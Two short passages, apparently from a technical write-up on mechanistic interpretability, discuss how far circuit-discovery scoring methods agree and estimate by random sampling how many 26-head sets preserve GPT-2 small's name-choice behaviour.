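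Li and Subramani's comparison of two scoring methods is also inconclusive. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared units) to 1 (identical circuits). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. The low overlap between methods may therefore reflect differences between the methods rather than the existence of many different circuits for each task. Li and Subramani also measured the damage from removing a circuit, not whether the circuit works by itself.

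The share of 26-head sets that preserve GPT-2 small's choice of name could be measured directly by testing a million random sets, which takes 17 minutes per prompt. If none preserved it, the share would be below about three in a million with 95 per cent confidence, and random sampling would be a poor way to search for a circuit. A share of one in 100,000 would be enough for sampling to find one within minutes.
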